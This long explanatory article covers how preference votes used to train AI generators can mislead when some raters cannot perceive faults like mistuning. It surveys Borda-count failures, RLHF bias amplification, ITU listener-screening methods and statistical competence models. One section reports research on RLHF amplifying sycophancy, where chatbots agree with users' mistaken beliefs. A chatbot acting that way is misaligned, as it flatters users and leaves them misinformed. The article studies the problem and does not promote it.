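Song B beats each of the other songs in a direct vote, but song A has the highest average because everyone prefers it to song C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes puts A ahead of B by 0.53. That lead implies A should win 63% of the votes between them, but it won 45%. Without C, B would have come first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

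Non-discriminators who only guess don't cause this problem. If the discriminators all share one set of scores, guessing pulls every song's average win rate towards 50% by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that the ranking matches average utility (how much people value each item on average) if the hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every item. The rater who was looking at a phone roughly fits that condition, but the woman with amusia doesn't, because how her scores differ from other people's depends on whether the song is in tune.

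Since the Borda count is an average over comparisons, it also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of rater and three responses, in which raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two. They also estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and found that for 20% of the questions, some change in the mix of comparisons altered the Borda ranking. So a developer who adds many similar songs to a dataset may change which of the existing songs scores highest, even if no rater changes their mind.

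Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on a real dataset, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful chatbot response and others the less harmful one. They then tested reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness votes scored the harmful response higher for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness votes and 25.1% for one trained on both, with no record of which question each rater had answered. These raters differed in their instructions, not their perception, but a reward model has the same difficulty when some raters judge tuning and others judge production.

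### Why anonymous votes can't reveal the average

Shirali and colleagues proved that no fitting method can work for every population if the data don't show who cast each vote. Their Proposition 5.1 concerns the ranking of items by average reward, meaning how much raters value each item on average. If there are at least two items and two types of rater, and choice probabilities change smoothly with the strength of preference, no algorithm can learn this ranking from anonymous votes well enough to beat a random ranking by any fixed margin for every possible population, however much data it has.

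One of their proofs uses raters who behave like non-discriminators who guess. It starts with a population in which everyone values song B 1 point more than song A, so B gets 73% of the votes. It then replaces 90% of the people with raters who are indifferent, and has the remaining 10% value B 10 points more than A. B's average lead is still 1 point, but its share of the votes falls to about 55%. If 99% are indifferent and the rest value B 100 points more, its share falls to 50.5%. Continuing this way makes the votes indistinguishable from coin flips. The same steps applied to a population that prefers A lead to the same coin flips, so no algorithm can determine from the votes which population produced them.

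The 60–40 vote for song A illustrates the problem without going to such extremes:

- Everyone might have the same mild preference for A, with a lead of 0.41. The average then favours A.
- Or 82% might not notice the tuning and prefer A by 1 point, while the other 18% can't bear the flat voice and prefer B by 6. A again gets 60% of the votes, but the average favours B by 0.26.

A million more anonymous votes on this pair wouldn't distinguish these two populations. Votes are a poor measure of strong preferences because someone who prefers B by 6 points already chooses it 99.8% of the time, and a preference of 60 points could hardly raise that rate. For the same reason, Procaccia and colleagues prove that any method's scores can be arbitrarily far from the average, even with only two types of rater and unlimited data.

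In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the highest average utility a developer could achieve with what a method achieves in the worst case. They put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. If people choose an item worth 1 over an item worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, and each casts one vote, every method has a worst case in which it achieves less than 40% of the possible average. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee than Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in a vote. The gap between them can become very large when training also has to keep the model close to its starting point. These worst cases don't indicate how much utility would be lost with a typical music dataset.

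Having each person vote twice on the same pair helps distinguish a uniform mild preference from a divided population. If the two votes are independent, 36% of people in the uniform population will choose A both times. In the divided population, about 44% will, because almost all of A's votes come from the 82% who don't notice the tuning, and each of them chooses A about 73% of the time. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of votes from the same person to estimate how much raters differ and to correct the training objective. The correction is approximate, and people who remember their first answer would make it less accurate. Collecting repeat votes also conflicts with Barreto and colleagues' advice to use a new rater for every vote, although two votes from each of many people would partly satisfy both.

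To get more information from anonymous votes, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. On the combined chatbot data, the ranges were wider relative to the differences between responses than on either set alone, a sign that the votes mixed different criteria. Judging responses by the low end of their range reduced the share of prompts on which one model preferred a harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4%. But the width of the range depends on the statistical form the researchers chose, and it can't show whether listeners disagreed about a song because their tastes differed or because half of them were guessing.

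A developer may not want the average reward anyway. The average includes people who can't hear the tuning and so give it no weight, whereas a developer who wants songs in tune may care only about people who can hear it. Anonymous votes don't determine those listeners' preferences either, because a population with many guessers can produce the same totals as one in which everybody hears the difference and tastes vary. Liu and colleagues regard choosing what to estimate as the central statistical challenge when raters differ.

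### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

A small error in the reward model can become a large one in the generator. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this happens. In theory, the best generator under RLHF's objective takes the original probability of each output and multiplies it by exp(k × r), where r is the output's reward and k is the strength of optimisation. The value of k rises when the developer charges the generator less for straying from its starting point. If a generator makes only two kinds of song, and all songs of one kind have the same reward, then

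new odds = old odds × exp(k × reward gap)

Suppose the generator starts by making flat, full songs half the time and thin, in-tune songs the other half, and raters prefer the flat ones by 55 to 45. This gives the flat songs a reward lead of 0.20.

| Strength of optimisation (k) | Share of flat songs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

The generator reproduces the raters' split at k = 1, but by k = 20 it has nearly stopped making songs that 45% of raters preferred. If non-discriminators had only guessed, the reward lead would have been smaller but would have favoured the in-tune songs, and optimisation would have increased their share more slowly.

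Another common technique, best-of-N, draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. It can amplify a bias even faster. In this example, however small the reward lead of flat songs, best-of-five picks a flat song whenever at least one of the five is flat, which happens 97% of the time. The effect would be weaker with real songs, which also vary in many other ways that affect their scores.

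The amplification also depends on how often the generator produces the fault before optimisation. If only 1% of its songs are flat, optimisation at k = 10 raises the share to about 7%, and if none are, there is nothing to amplify. Shapira and colleagues show that a fault can spread even when outputs with it score worse on average. This can happen if a few of those outputs score extremely well, because strong optimisation concentrates on the highest scores.

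They tested the theory on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

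Some of the raters behind such rewards may be non-discriminators. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater who shares the user's misconception will favour the answer that repeats it. She can't tell which answer is correct, so she goes by which one agrees with what she already believes. The researchers haven't tested this explanation, and raters might also prefer agreement because it seems kinder. But the amplification doesn't depend on why the raters are biased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to changes in raters' state.

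Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output shows the unwanted behaviour, just large enough to stop optimisation from making the behaviour more common. This requires a reliable detector. Software that measures pitch might detect flat singing, but the generator could learn to exploit the software's mistakes, just as it exploits the reward model's.

### What the models leave out

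The theorems mostly assume unlimited votes and a separate score for every output. A real reward model is a network trained on a limited number of pairs, and it scores new songs by the features they share with old ones. It may smooth out some inconsistencies in the votes and introduce new errors. Optimisation in practice also doesn't reach the theoretical best generator. Shapira and colleagues accept that these complications could change the amount of amplification.

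Elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a generator can produce endless songs and changes as developers train it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes this limit of the voting analogy. If a developer collects new votes after each round of training, the bias might partly correct itself. Once nearly every song has full production, people who can't hear the tuning will have less difference in production to judge by, so they will guess more often and the discriminators' votes will have more influence. This correction can't happen if the developer keeps using the old reward model.

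The calculations assume, for simplicity, that q is the same for every pair. But the reasoning that gave 70% for a 50-cent error in the mistuning test also implies that about 98% of listeners were guessing when the voice was 10 cents off and 37% when it was 100 cents off. Votes from such listeners would train a generator to avoid gross pitch errors, but they would contain almost no information about small ones, so any advantage in production could decide the vote when the errors are small.

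## Selecting raters by testing their perception

A developer who wants raters to judge tuning rather than production can test what they hear and count only the votes of those who pass. Audio engineers have worked this way since the 1990s. Broadcasters that compress sound to save bandwidth need to know how audible the damage is, so they need listeners who can hear it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency behind the speech-rating procedures, also publishes methods for choosing such listeners.

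### MUSHRA

The ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes MUSHRA (multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor). The test suits sound with fairly obvious faults, such as heavily compressed audio.

1. The experimenters recruit people who have normal hearing and experience of listening critically, and train them on the clips and kinds of fault in the test.
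2. For each excerpt, which lasts about ten seconds, a listener gets the original recording, labelled as the reference, and a set of unlabelled versions. A test of eight compression systems has 11 unlabelled versions. Eight come from the systems, and one, the hidden reference, is an exact copy of the original. The other two are anchors, which the experimenters have damaged on purpose. The low anchor has nothing above 3,500 Hz and the mid-range anchor has nothing above 7,000 Hz.
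3. The listener switches freely between the versions and scores each from 0 to 100. The top fifth of the scale means "excellent" and the bottom fifth "bad".
4. Some items come up again, so the experimenters can see how closely each listener repeats their scores.
5. The experimenters exclude listeners who scored the hidden reference or the mid-range anchor wrongly too often.

The last step works because the experimenters know roughly how those two versions should score. The hidden reference is identical to the labelled original, so it should score close to 100, and the mid-range anchor has lost its treble, so it should score lower. The experimenters exclude anyone who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the excerpts, or the mid-range anchor above 90 on more than 15%. But if more than 25% of listeners score an excerpt's anchor above 90, that excerpt probably had little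 treble to lose and shouldn't count against anyone.

The ITU suggests 12 excerpts for eight systems. A listener who hears 12 excerpts can fail each rule at most once, because 15% of 12 is 1.8.

| Excerpt | Her score for the hidden reference | Her score for the mid-range anchor | Listeners who scored the anchor above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choir | 84 | 62 | 1 of 20 |
| Pop song | 95 | 93 | 2 of 20 |
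| Solo double bass | 100 | 96 | 9 of 20 |
| The other nine | 92–100 | 30–75 | 0–2 of 20 |

She scored the hidden reference below 90 once, which is 8.3% of the excerpts and within the limit. She scored the anchor above 90 twice, or 16.7%, which would exclude her. But 45% of the panel also scored the anchor above 90 for the double bass, so that excerpt doesn't count and she stays. In a test with only five or six excerpts, a single slip would have excluded her.

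These rules test whether a listener notices missing treble. Suppose the reference in a MUSHRA test is a well-tuned song and one of the unlabelled versions has the voice 50 cents flat. The woman with amusia who chose song A would pass both rules, because she would give the hidden reference 100 and hear that the anchors were dull. But she would also give the flat version 100. A standard hearing test wouldn't detect her amusia either, because it only measures how faint a tone a person can hear. The ITU recommends that anchors resemble the faults under test, so a test of tuning would need an anchor that is out of tune.

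### Selecting listeners for small faults

For faults that many people miss, experimenters use a stricter and older procedure, BS.1116, whose current edition is the ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015). The listener hears the original, labelled A, and two other versions, B and C, one of which is a copy of the original and the other the processed version. She must grade either B or C 5.0 ("imperceptible") and the other lower, down to 1.0 ("very annoying"). Some cautious people hear a faint fault but won't report it, so allowing only one 5.0 makes the listener give her best guess.

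The experimenters then subtract the hidden original's grade from the processed version's. The result is negative when the listener picked the right one as damaged. Someone who guesses will get about as many positive differences as negative ones, so their average will be close to zero. A one-sided t-test checks whether the average is convincingly below zero:

t = mean difference / (standard deviation / √number of trials)

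If a listener's 16 trials have a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, t is −2.0. This is beyond −1.75, the usual 5% cut-off for 16 trials, so the experimenters keep her grades. If the mean were −0.2 with the same standard deviation, t would be −1.0 and they would discard all her grades. About one in 20 listeners who are only guessing will still pass.

Easy items can let a listener pass this test while guessing on the hard ones. Suppose a listener guesses on 12 hard trials, with six differences of +0.5 and six of −0.5, but hears four obvious faults and grades each of them 3 points down. His mean is −0.75, his standard deviation is 1.41 and his t is −2.12, so he passes as an expert. Without the four easy trials, his mean is zero. The ITU therefore recommends leaving easy items out of the t-test. Checking a music dataset's raters only with obvious pitch errors would have the same flaw.

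The opposite problem arises when nobody hears any fault, either because the systems are excellent or because the listeners aren't good enough. An earlier edition of the ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (1997) suggests adding anchors that experts are known to hear and inexperienced listeners are known to miss. If some listeners miss them, the experimenters have to replace those listeners and run the test again.

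BS.1116 also restricts the reasons for excluding listeners. Failing to hear the difference is a good reason, but the ITU calls exclusion for disagreeing with the average "never justifiable". Its example is a listener who identifies the processed version every time and always gives it the lowest possible grade. She clearly hears the difference, and discarding her unusual grades would fit the data to the experimenter's expectations. By the same reasoning, the record producer who heard the flat voice in song A and liked it would stay on the panel.

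Listeners get up to three hours of training before the graded session, partly in small groups that discuss the faults they hear. This can turn some people who start with low ability into experts for that test, so failing once doesn't mean someone will never hear the differences. Training is less promising for amusia, which can persist through years of music lessons.

### eGauge

Another approach is to use the scores themselves to find out who can tell the items apart. The ITU's *Methods for Assessor Screening* (2014) describes software called eGauge (for "expertise gauge") that does this when listeners have scored the same items at least twice. It separates the variation in a listener's scores into differences between items and differences between repeats of the same item, and calculates

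discrimination = variation between items / variation between repeats

reliability = the panel's average spread of scores / variation between repeats

The table applies these formulas to three listeners who each scored three items twice, assuming that the panel's average spread is 16.

| Listener | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Discrimination | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80, 76 | 60, 64 | 40, 40 | 136.5 | 3 |
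| Ben | 61, 60 | 60, 61 | 60, 60 | 0.5 | 48 |
| Carla | 100, 70 | 60, 40 | 20, 0 | 9.9 | 0.06 |

Ben is by far the most reliable of the three, but only because he gives everything about the same score. Carla separates the items clearly but can't repeat her scores.

To set the passing level, eGauge shuffles the scores that each listener gave to the different systems, recalculates both measures, and repeats this 150 times per listener. This shows the level that random scoring would produce, which the ITU calls the noise floor. The software then plots reliability on the horizontal axis and discrimination on the vertical axis, with a line marking the noise floor for each. Only listeners in the top right quarter, who are above the noise floor on both measures, stay in the analysis. Ben would probably land at the bottom right and Carla at the top left. eGauge also measures how far each listener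 agrees with the panel, but the experimenters don't exclude anyone for disagreeing.

eGauge infers discrimination from ratings, so it can't distinguish someone who hears no difference from someone who hears it and likes both versions equally. Jepsen and Jensen's triangle test could, because it tested for the difference directly. eGauge would also pass the woman with amusia if the test songs differed in production, because she would spread her scores widely and repeat them closely, which is all the top right quarter requires.

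### Screening eyes and palates

Panels that judge pictures take more direct tests. In BT.500, its television picture standard, the ITU (2023) recommends checking viewers' sharpness of vision with an eye chart and their colour vision with a test such as the Ishihara plates, which show numbers made of coloured dots. The plates take a few minutes and measure an ability that a panel judging colour needs. Under MUSHRA and BS.1116, listeners should have normal hearing, but neither method includes an equivalent test for pitch. Listening panels could use the tests for diagnosing amusia.

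BT.500 is less protective of dissenters than BS.1116. In one of its procedures, experimenters correlate each viewer's scores with the panel's average and drop anyone below a cut-off. The cut-off is either one standard deviation below the typical correlation or a fixed value (0.85 or 0.7, depending on the rating method), whichever is lower. When the standard-deviation cut-off applies and the correlations are normally distributed, this removes about 16% of the panel, however good its members are. It also removes people with unusual but stable taste.

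Another BT.500 procedure keeps most of those people. The experimenters count how many of a viewer's scores are far from the average, typically by two standard deviations. They drop the viewer only if more than 5% of her scores are that far off and those scores are split fairly evenly between high and low. A viewer with 100 scores would be dropped if four were far too high and three far too low, but kept if seven were far too high and none too low, because she would then seem generous rather than erratic. The ITU limits this procedure to panels of non-experts, preferably with fewer than 20 members.

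Food companies choose tasters using ISO 8586, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Candidates typically identify basic tastes and common smells, find the odd sample out in triangle tests, and rank solutions by strength. Those who do well then train, and the panel leader keeps checking their results. The terms eGauge borrows from this standard reflect how much a person has demonstrated. A "naive" assessor meets no particular criterion, a "selected" assessor has shown the ability to do the test, and an "expert" is a selected assessor with sharp senses and experience who gives consistent, repeatable assessments.

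Even a good general test can miss a specific deficit, such as an inability to taste PROP or smell androstenone. To find people with such a deficit, the panel leader would have to test candidates with that substance.

### Hearing checks and attention checks online

Many raters of AI output work at home, where nobody can control the room or the equipment. The ITU (2021) covers this situation for speech in its standard P.808, which it presents as a complement to laboratory tests. *An Open Source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* describes software that checks listeners' surroundings and headphones and looks for suspicious patterns in their ratings. A headphone check can play a different number to each ear and ask for the sum, which a listener with only one working earpiece will get wrong.

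Cartwright, Pardo and colleagues moved MUSHRA onto the web and screened participants by having them count tones between 55 and 10,000 Hz. A wrong count could mean poor hearing or poor speakers, but the experimenters don't need to know which, because either would make the ratings less useful. However, a person can count tones without being able to tell which is higher, so someone with amusia could pass.

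Online tests also include attention checks. In a trapping question, a voice interrupts the clip and tells the listener which score to choose. A gold item might be a clip so noisy that anyone paying attention would score it low. These checks would probably catch the rater who was looking at a phone, if they came up while he was distracted. The woman with amusia would pass them all, because she can follow a spoken instruction and hear loud noise.

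Monitoring behaviour has the same limit, because an annotator could work diligently and still miss every tuning error. For *MuChin* (2024), a dataset of music descriptions in Chinese, the researchers could score annotators' accuracy in marking a song's structure. They had no correct answers for the descriptions, so they reviewed a random 20% of each annotator's work and tracked signs of engagement, such as how often the person used the progress bar or skipped tasks.

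A gold item tests perception only if answering it correctly requires the ability being tested. For song A, a suitable item would be two versions of one song, identical except that the voice in one is 50 cents flat.

### How music projects choose their raters

Qualification tests in music research vary in difficulty. All nine MusicPrefs raters scored 100% on theirs, so it excluded nobody. The test came from *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023), which used it to choose crowdworkers to judge computer-written continuations and accompaniments. The MusicPrefs raters still showed a sign of careless voting. Huang and colleagues found that they chose the second recording as more musical in 52.4% of decided votes, slightly more than chance would explain (p = 0.03). That could happen if about 5% of the votes went to the second recording automatically and the rest split evenly. The researchers had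 randomised the order, so the bias shouldn't have favoured any one generator.

*REFFLY* (2024), a project on fitting lyrics to melodies, used a harder test. Candidates judged the opening verses of nine songs for which the researchers had reference answers, and 49 of 87 (56%) qualified. Those who qualified still disagreed a lot, with an average correlation of only 0.43 between two people's answers.

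To select raters for *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (2025), Tjandra, Wu and colleagues first had experts score a set of clips. Candidates then scored the same clips, and 158 people qualified because their scores correlated with the experts' above 0.7 on production quality and complexity. The researchers didn't test candidates on the other two qualities, enjoyment and usefulness, which they regard as more subjective. This avoids treating the experts' taste as a correct answer.

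A correlation of 0.7 is a moderate standard, since the experts' scores then account for about half of the variation in a rater's scores. Correlation also doesn't measure generosity, so a rater who scored every clip three points below the experts would have a perfect correlation. Production quality covers things like clarity and the balance of frequencies, while complexity is how many components the sound has. Neither involves tuning, so a rater with amusia might do well on both and then give enjoyment scores that took no account of pitch.

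Selecting raters who hear production quality well may also change the enjoyment scores, if such people care more about production than most listeners do. Tjandra and colleagues' paper describes the 158 raters as representing "diverse subjective opinions from the general public". But *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with that paper, describes them as annotators with audio-related backgrounds. If the second description is right, their enjoyment scores are weak evidence of what the public enjoys.

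In *SongBench*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) made the strictest selection, for a dataset of AI-generated songs. They started with 29 people who had professional backgrounds in music, asked them to rank music generators by quality, and dropped those who got the order wrong. They plotted the rest by how closely their scores matched those of four leading experts and by how well they separated the generators, then chose the ten who did best on both. About two-thirds of the professionals did not make the panel, which is a good reason not to treat a professional background as proof of ability.

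The plot resembles eGauge's but uses agreement instead of reliability, so a professional who heard everything the four experts heard but weighed it differently could be excluded. The panel then scored each song on seven qualities, including vocals, for which pitch stability was one of the criteria. The researchers also looked for anomalies by comparing scores with how they had expected each generator to perform, and reviewed or removed songs on which the raters disagreed widely. They ended up with 11,717 of the 20,000 songs. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a stable professional consensus, but they had selected both people and songs partly for agreement, a kind of filtering that BS.1116 warns against.

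### When there is no original recording

MUSHRA and BS.1116 depend on an original recording. A listener who gives the hidden reference 70 has made a mistake, because it is identical to the version labelled as perfect. A rating of 70 for a newly generated song is an opinion that can't be checked this way, because the song has no original.

The ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019) covers tests of this kind. The listener judges each item against an "internal reference", her own expectation of how it should sound. To screen listeners, the experimenters repeat at least two samples and check reliability and discrimination. They also include systems of well-understood quality where they can. But two listeners with different expectations can both pass the screening while giving opposite scores, because their scores can be equally reliable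 and discriminating.

The MusicEval team hid human recordings among generated ones, but this only partly substitutes for a reference. A rater might give a human recording a low score because they weren't paying attention or because they dislike the song.

A developer can avoid the problem by making a reference. If the voice is on a separate track, the developer can use software to shift it by 50 cents and ask raters which version is out of tune. As in the mistuning test, every question has a correct answer, but passing shows only that raters can hear mistuning when they know to listen for it. The developer also has to know which faults to test for, and a new generator may produce faults that nobody has anticipated.

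### What screening gains and what it costs

Suppose the test plays ten pairs, and candidates must pick the mistuned version in at least eight to pass. If 60% of candidates can't hear a 50-cent error and guess, while the other 40% pick correctly 95% of the time, about 5.5% of the guessers and 99% of the others will pass. Non-discriminators then make up about 8% of the panel instead of 60%. In the earlier example, where non-discriminators followed a misleading cue, the two songs tied when 60% of the panel were non-discriminators. With the screened panel, the better song gets 76% of the votes.

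The developer has to test about 23 people for every ten who pass. Many listeners will also fall between the two groups, hearing the error in some pairs and missing it in others. Someone who hears it in half the pairs and guesses on the rest will get 75% right on average, and has about a 53% chance of passing.

Few studies measure how much screening raters improves the ratings. The open-source P.808 project took the right approach for speech by comparing online scores with laboratory scores and measuring the effect of individual checks. *REFFLY* and *SongBench* report pass rates, which show how many people the researchers excluded but not whether the final ratings became more accurate. To measure that, researchers would need to have the rejected candidates rate the same songs as the selected raters, then compare both groups' ratings with a known answer. The same data would show how far the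 selected raters' tastes differ from everyone else's.

In the calculation, screening excludes 57% of the candidates, including nearly everyone who can't hear the fault. Those people may make up most of the song's audience. In the MUSHRA standard, the ITU tells experimenters to weigh the efficiency of screening against the "risk of limiting the relevance of the result too much". It also states that the results are, in principle, valid only for the listeners who took part. A larger panel makes it more reasonable to generalize the results, but only to other experienced listeners.

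For small faults, the ITU doesn't primarily intend test results to apply to the general public. It uses experts because they can find, in one session, problems that ordinary users may come to notice after using a system for a long time. That is plausible for compression, where people hear the same kind of damage every day. The same reasoning wouldn't apply to a listener with amusia, who may never notice that a singer is flat, even after hearing the song many times.

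Listeners also differ in which faults they hear well, so one pass mark can't qualify someone for every test. The ITU notes that the same people may be expert enough for some experiments in a series but not others. It recommends allowing for these differences by using larger panels and being cautious about excluding people. A developer who wants ratings of tuning, rhythm and production may therefore need three perceptual tests, and may end up with a different panel for each.

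## Estimating each rater's competence from the ratings

Perceptual tests take time, and a developer who already has a set of votes may be unable to call the raters back. Several statistical methods estimate from the votes alone which raters can judge what they are rating. Most of them assume that people who know the right answer will agree with each other, while people who guess will agree with others only by chance.

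### The Dawid–Skene method

The classic method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to measure how often each observer makes mistakes in compiling a patient's record when nobody knows the true answers. With an answer key, they could have counted each observer's errors. With known error rates, they could have worked out the likeliest answers. They had neither, so they estimated each from the other in turn. *DAiSEE* (2016), a dataset of video clips labelled for how engaged the viewer looks, sets out the procedure in four steps:

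1. Estimate the right answer to each item from everyone's votes.
2. Compare each rater's votes with those answers to estimate their error rate.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates settle or a set number of rounds is up.

This is the expectation–maximisation procedure that Bodington used to look for random wine judges.

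Suppose five people hear eight pairs of recordings and say which version in each pair, A or B, is out of tune. The majority answers are A B A A B B A A.

| Rater | Votes on pairs 1–8 | Agreement with the majority | Agreement after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B A A B B A B | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | A B A A B B A B | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 3 | A A B A B A A A | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 4 | B B B A A B A A | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
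| 5 | A A A B B B B A | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

On pair 8, raters 3, 4 and 5 outvoted raters 1 and 2. In the third step, a rater who is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.95 for someone who is right 7 times in 8 and 0.51 for someone who is right 5 times in 8. The two votes for B now weigh 3.89 and the three votes for A weigh 1.53, so B becomes the likelier answer, with a probability of 91%. Taking B as settled, the second round gives raters 1 and 2 a perfect record and puts the others at chance. (The real method carries the probabilities forward instead of settling each answer.)

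The full method also estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. This would detect a rater who clicks the left-hand button whenever she is unsure, because nearly all her mistakes would come when the correct answer is on the right.

Gao and Zhou (2013) prove in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that the method can succeed even when most raters guess, whereas a majority vote can then keep making mistakes however many people vote. One of their measures of a rater's usefulness is (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the rater is right. Someone who is right 90% of the time scores 0.64 and someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.04, so the first is as useful as 16 of the second. Someone who is right only 10% of the time also scores 0.64, because reversing their votes would make them right 90% of the time.

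If every answer and every rater's accuracy were reversed, the votes would be equally probable, so the data fit two opposite solutions equally well. Gao and Zhou choose between them by assuming that raters are right more than half the time on average. The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states explicitly. Raters 3, 4 and 5 roughly satisfy this, since each misses different pairs. Gao and Zhou warn that the method is more sensitive to wrong assumptions than a majority vote.

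### Adding competence to the Bradley–Terry model

For pairwise preferences, the usual approach is to give each rater a competence parameter b in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

When b is near zero, the rater chooses at random, no matter how much the songs differ in quality. When b is high, she nearly always picks the better song, even if the difference is small. When b is negative, she tends to pick the worse one, perhaps because she misread the instructions or relies on a cue that is more common in worse songs. Her votes are still informative because the model can reverse them.

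Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, handles competence differently. Each rater has a probability η of following the ordinary Bradley–Terry choice and otherwise reports the opposite. If p is the ordinary probability of preferring A, then

P(A preferred to B) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

A fully competent rater has an η of 1, a rater who guesses has an η of 0.5, and a rater who reverses every choice has an η of 0. Chen and colleagues estimate η together with the items' scores, and use both to decide which pair to show to which rater next.

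| Rater | Picks the better song, lead of 1 | Picks the better song, lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| b = 0.5 | 62% | 92% |
| b = 1 | 73% | 99% |
| b = 3 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| b = −1 | 27% | 1% |
| Crowd-BT, η = 0.75 | 62% | 75% |

The rater with b = 0.5 and the rater with η = 0.75 choose similarly when two songs are close in quality, but not when they are far apart. The first resembles an ordinary listener in the mistuning test, who hears large pitch errors more often than small ones. The second behaves like someone who listens to half the pairs and clicks at random on the rest, so she picks the worse song about a quarter of the time even when it is much worse.

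Neither model can be fitted without an extra assumption, because doubling every rater's b and halving every difference between songs leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. A developer can fix the scale by setting the average b to 1. This also determines which end of the scale counts as good, but only by assuming that raters are competent on average.

Liu and colleagues point out in their survey of RLHF that one number per rater can be too simple, since someone may judge one kind of prompt well and another badly. The more basic limitation is that b measures how closely a rater follows the fitted scores, so if those scores mostly reflect production, a rater with a high b follows production.

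### Results with real raters

The Dawid–Skene method needs several votes per item, but most of the music datasets have one vote per pair. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, get around this by estimating competence while they train a language model, so the model's own predictions take the place of the other raters. They treat each label as a mixture:

P(label) = w × (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − w) / (number of options)

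Each rater has a weight w. At w = 1, the rater's labels follow the model's predictions, and at w = 0 the rater is guessing. The method doesn't need correct answers, but it does need an identifier that links each person's labels, as Music Arena has.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four human-labeled text datasets. In one, crowdworkers had marked whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, REALM classified 92.4% of test comments correctly, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training on the same labels and 96.3% for training on correct labels. With every label kept, majority vote gave 84.9%, Dawid–Skene 91.6% and REALM 93.5%. Most of the improvement over majority vote therefore came from estimating competence, and less from doing it inside the model. Across the three datasets whose raters varied widely in quality, REALM beat the best alternative by an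 average of 2.9 percentage points.

These datasets favour such methods. For the personal-attack data, the researchers kept only the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. REALM made almost no difference on the fourth dataset, which was labelled by trained raters of similar quality.

Raters can also differ in how they use a scale, which is a separate matter from competence. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models each person's score as

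score = slope × reward + offset

where the reward comes from a model trained on everyone's preferences. The offset is the rater's generosity, and the slope is how far she spreads her scores. Someone with few ratings has an unreliable slope, so PEBS moves it towards the average. The weight on her own estimate is

variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of her estimate)

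If her ratings suggest a slope of 20 and the average is 10, PEBS uses 15 when the error variance equals the variance between raters. If she has fewer ratings and the error variance is three times the variance between raters, it uses 12.5.

Raj tested this on 1,394 real people from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting a person's held-out scores fell by 8.58%, from 25.5 points with one line for everyone to 23.3 points with PEBS. Fitting each person separately, without moving the estimates towards the average, reduced the error by 7.02%. Most of the improvement with PEBS remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's predictions so that they carried no information, which shows that it came from the offsets.

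With PEBS, the model's accuracy at predicting which of two responses a person preferred stayed at 68.3%, because multiplying scores by a positive slope and adding an offset never changes which response scores higher. PEBS helps a developer who trains on scores, but it doesn't identify who can hear a difference. A nearly flat slope could come from a listener who hears the differences but scores cautiously, or from one who can't hear them.

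### Results with simulated raters

Researchers rarely know the true competence of real raters. They can check their estimates on simulated raters, whose competence they set themselves, but the simulated mistakes are only as realistic as the rule that produces them.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre annotators. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered the right label 88.7% of the time, compared with 85.4% for a majority vote. The method helped even though most of the annotators were mediocre, because their errors were independent.

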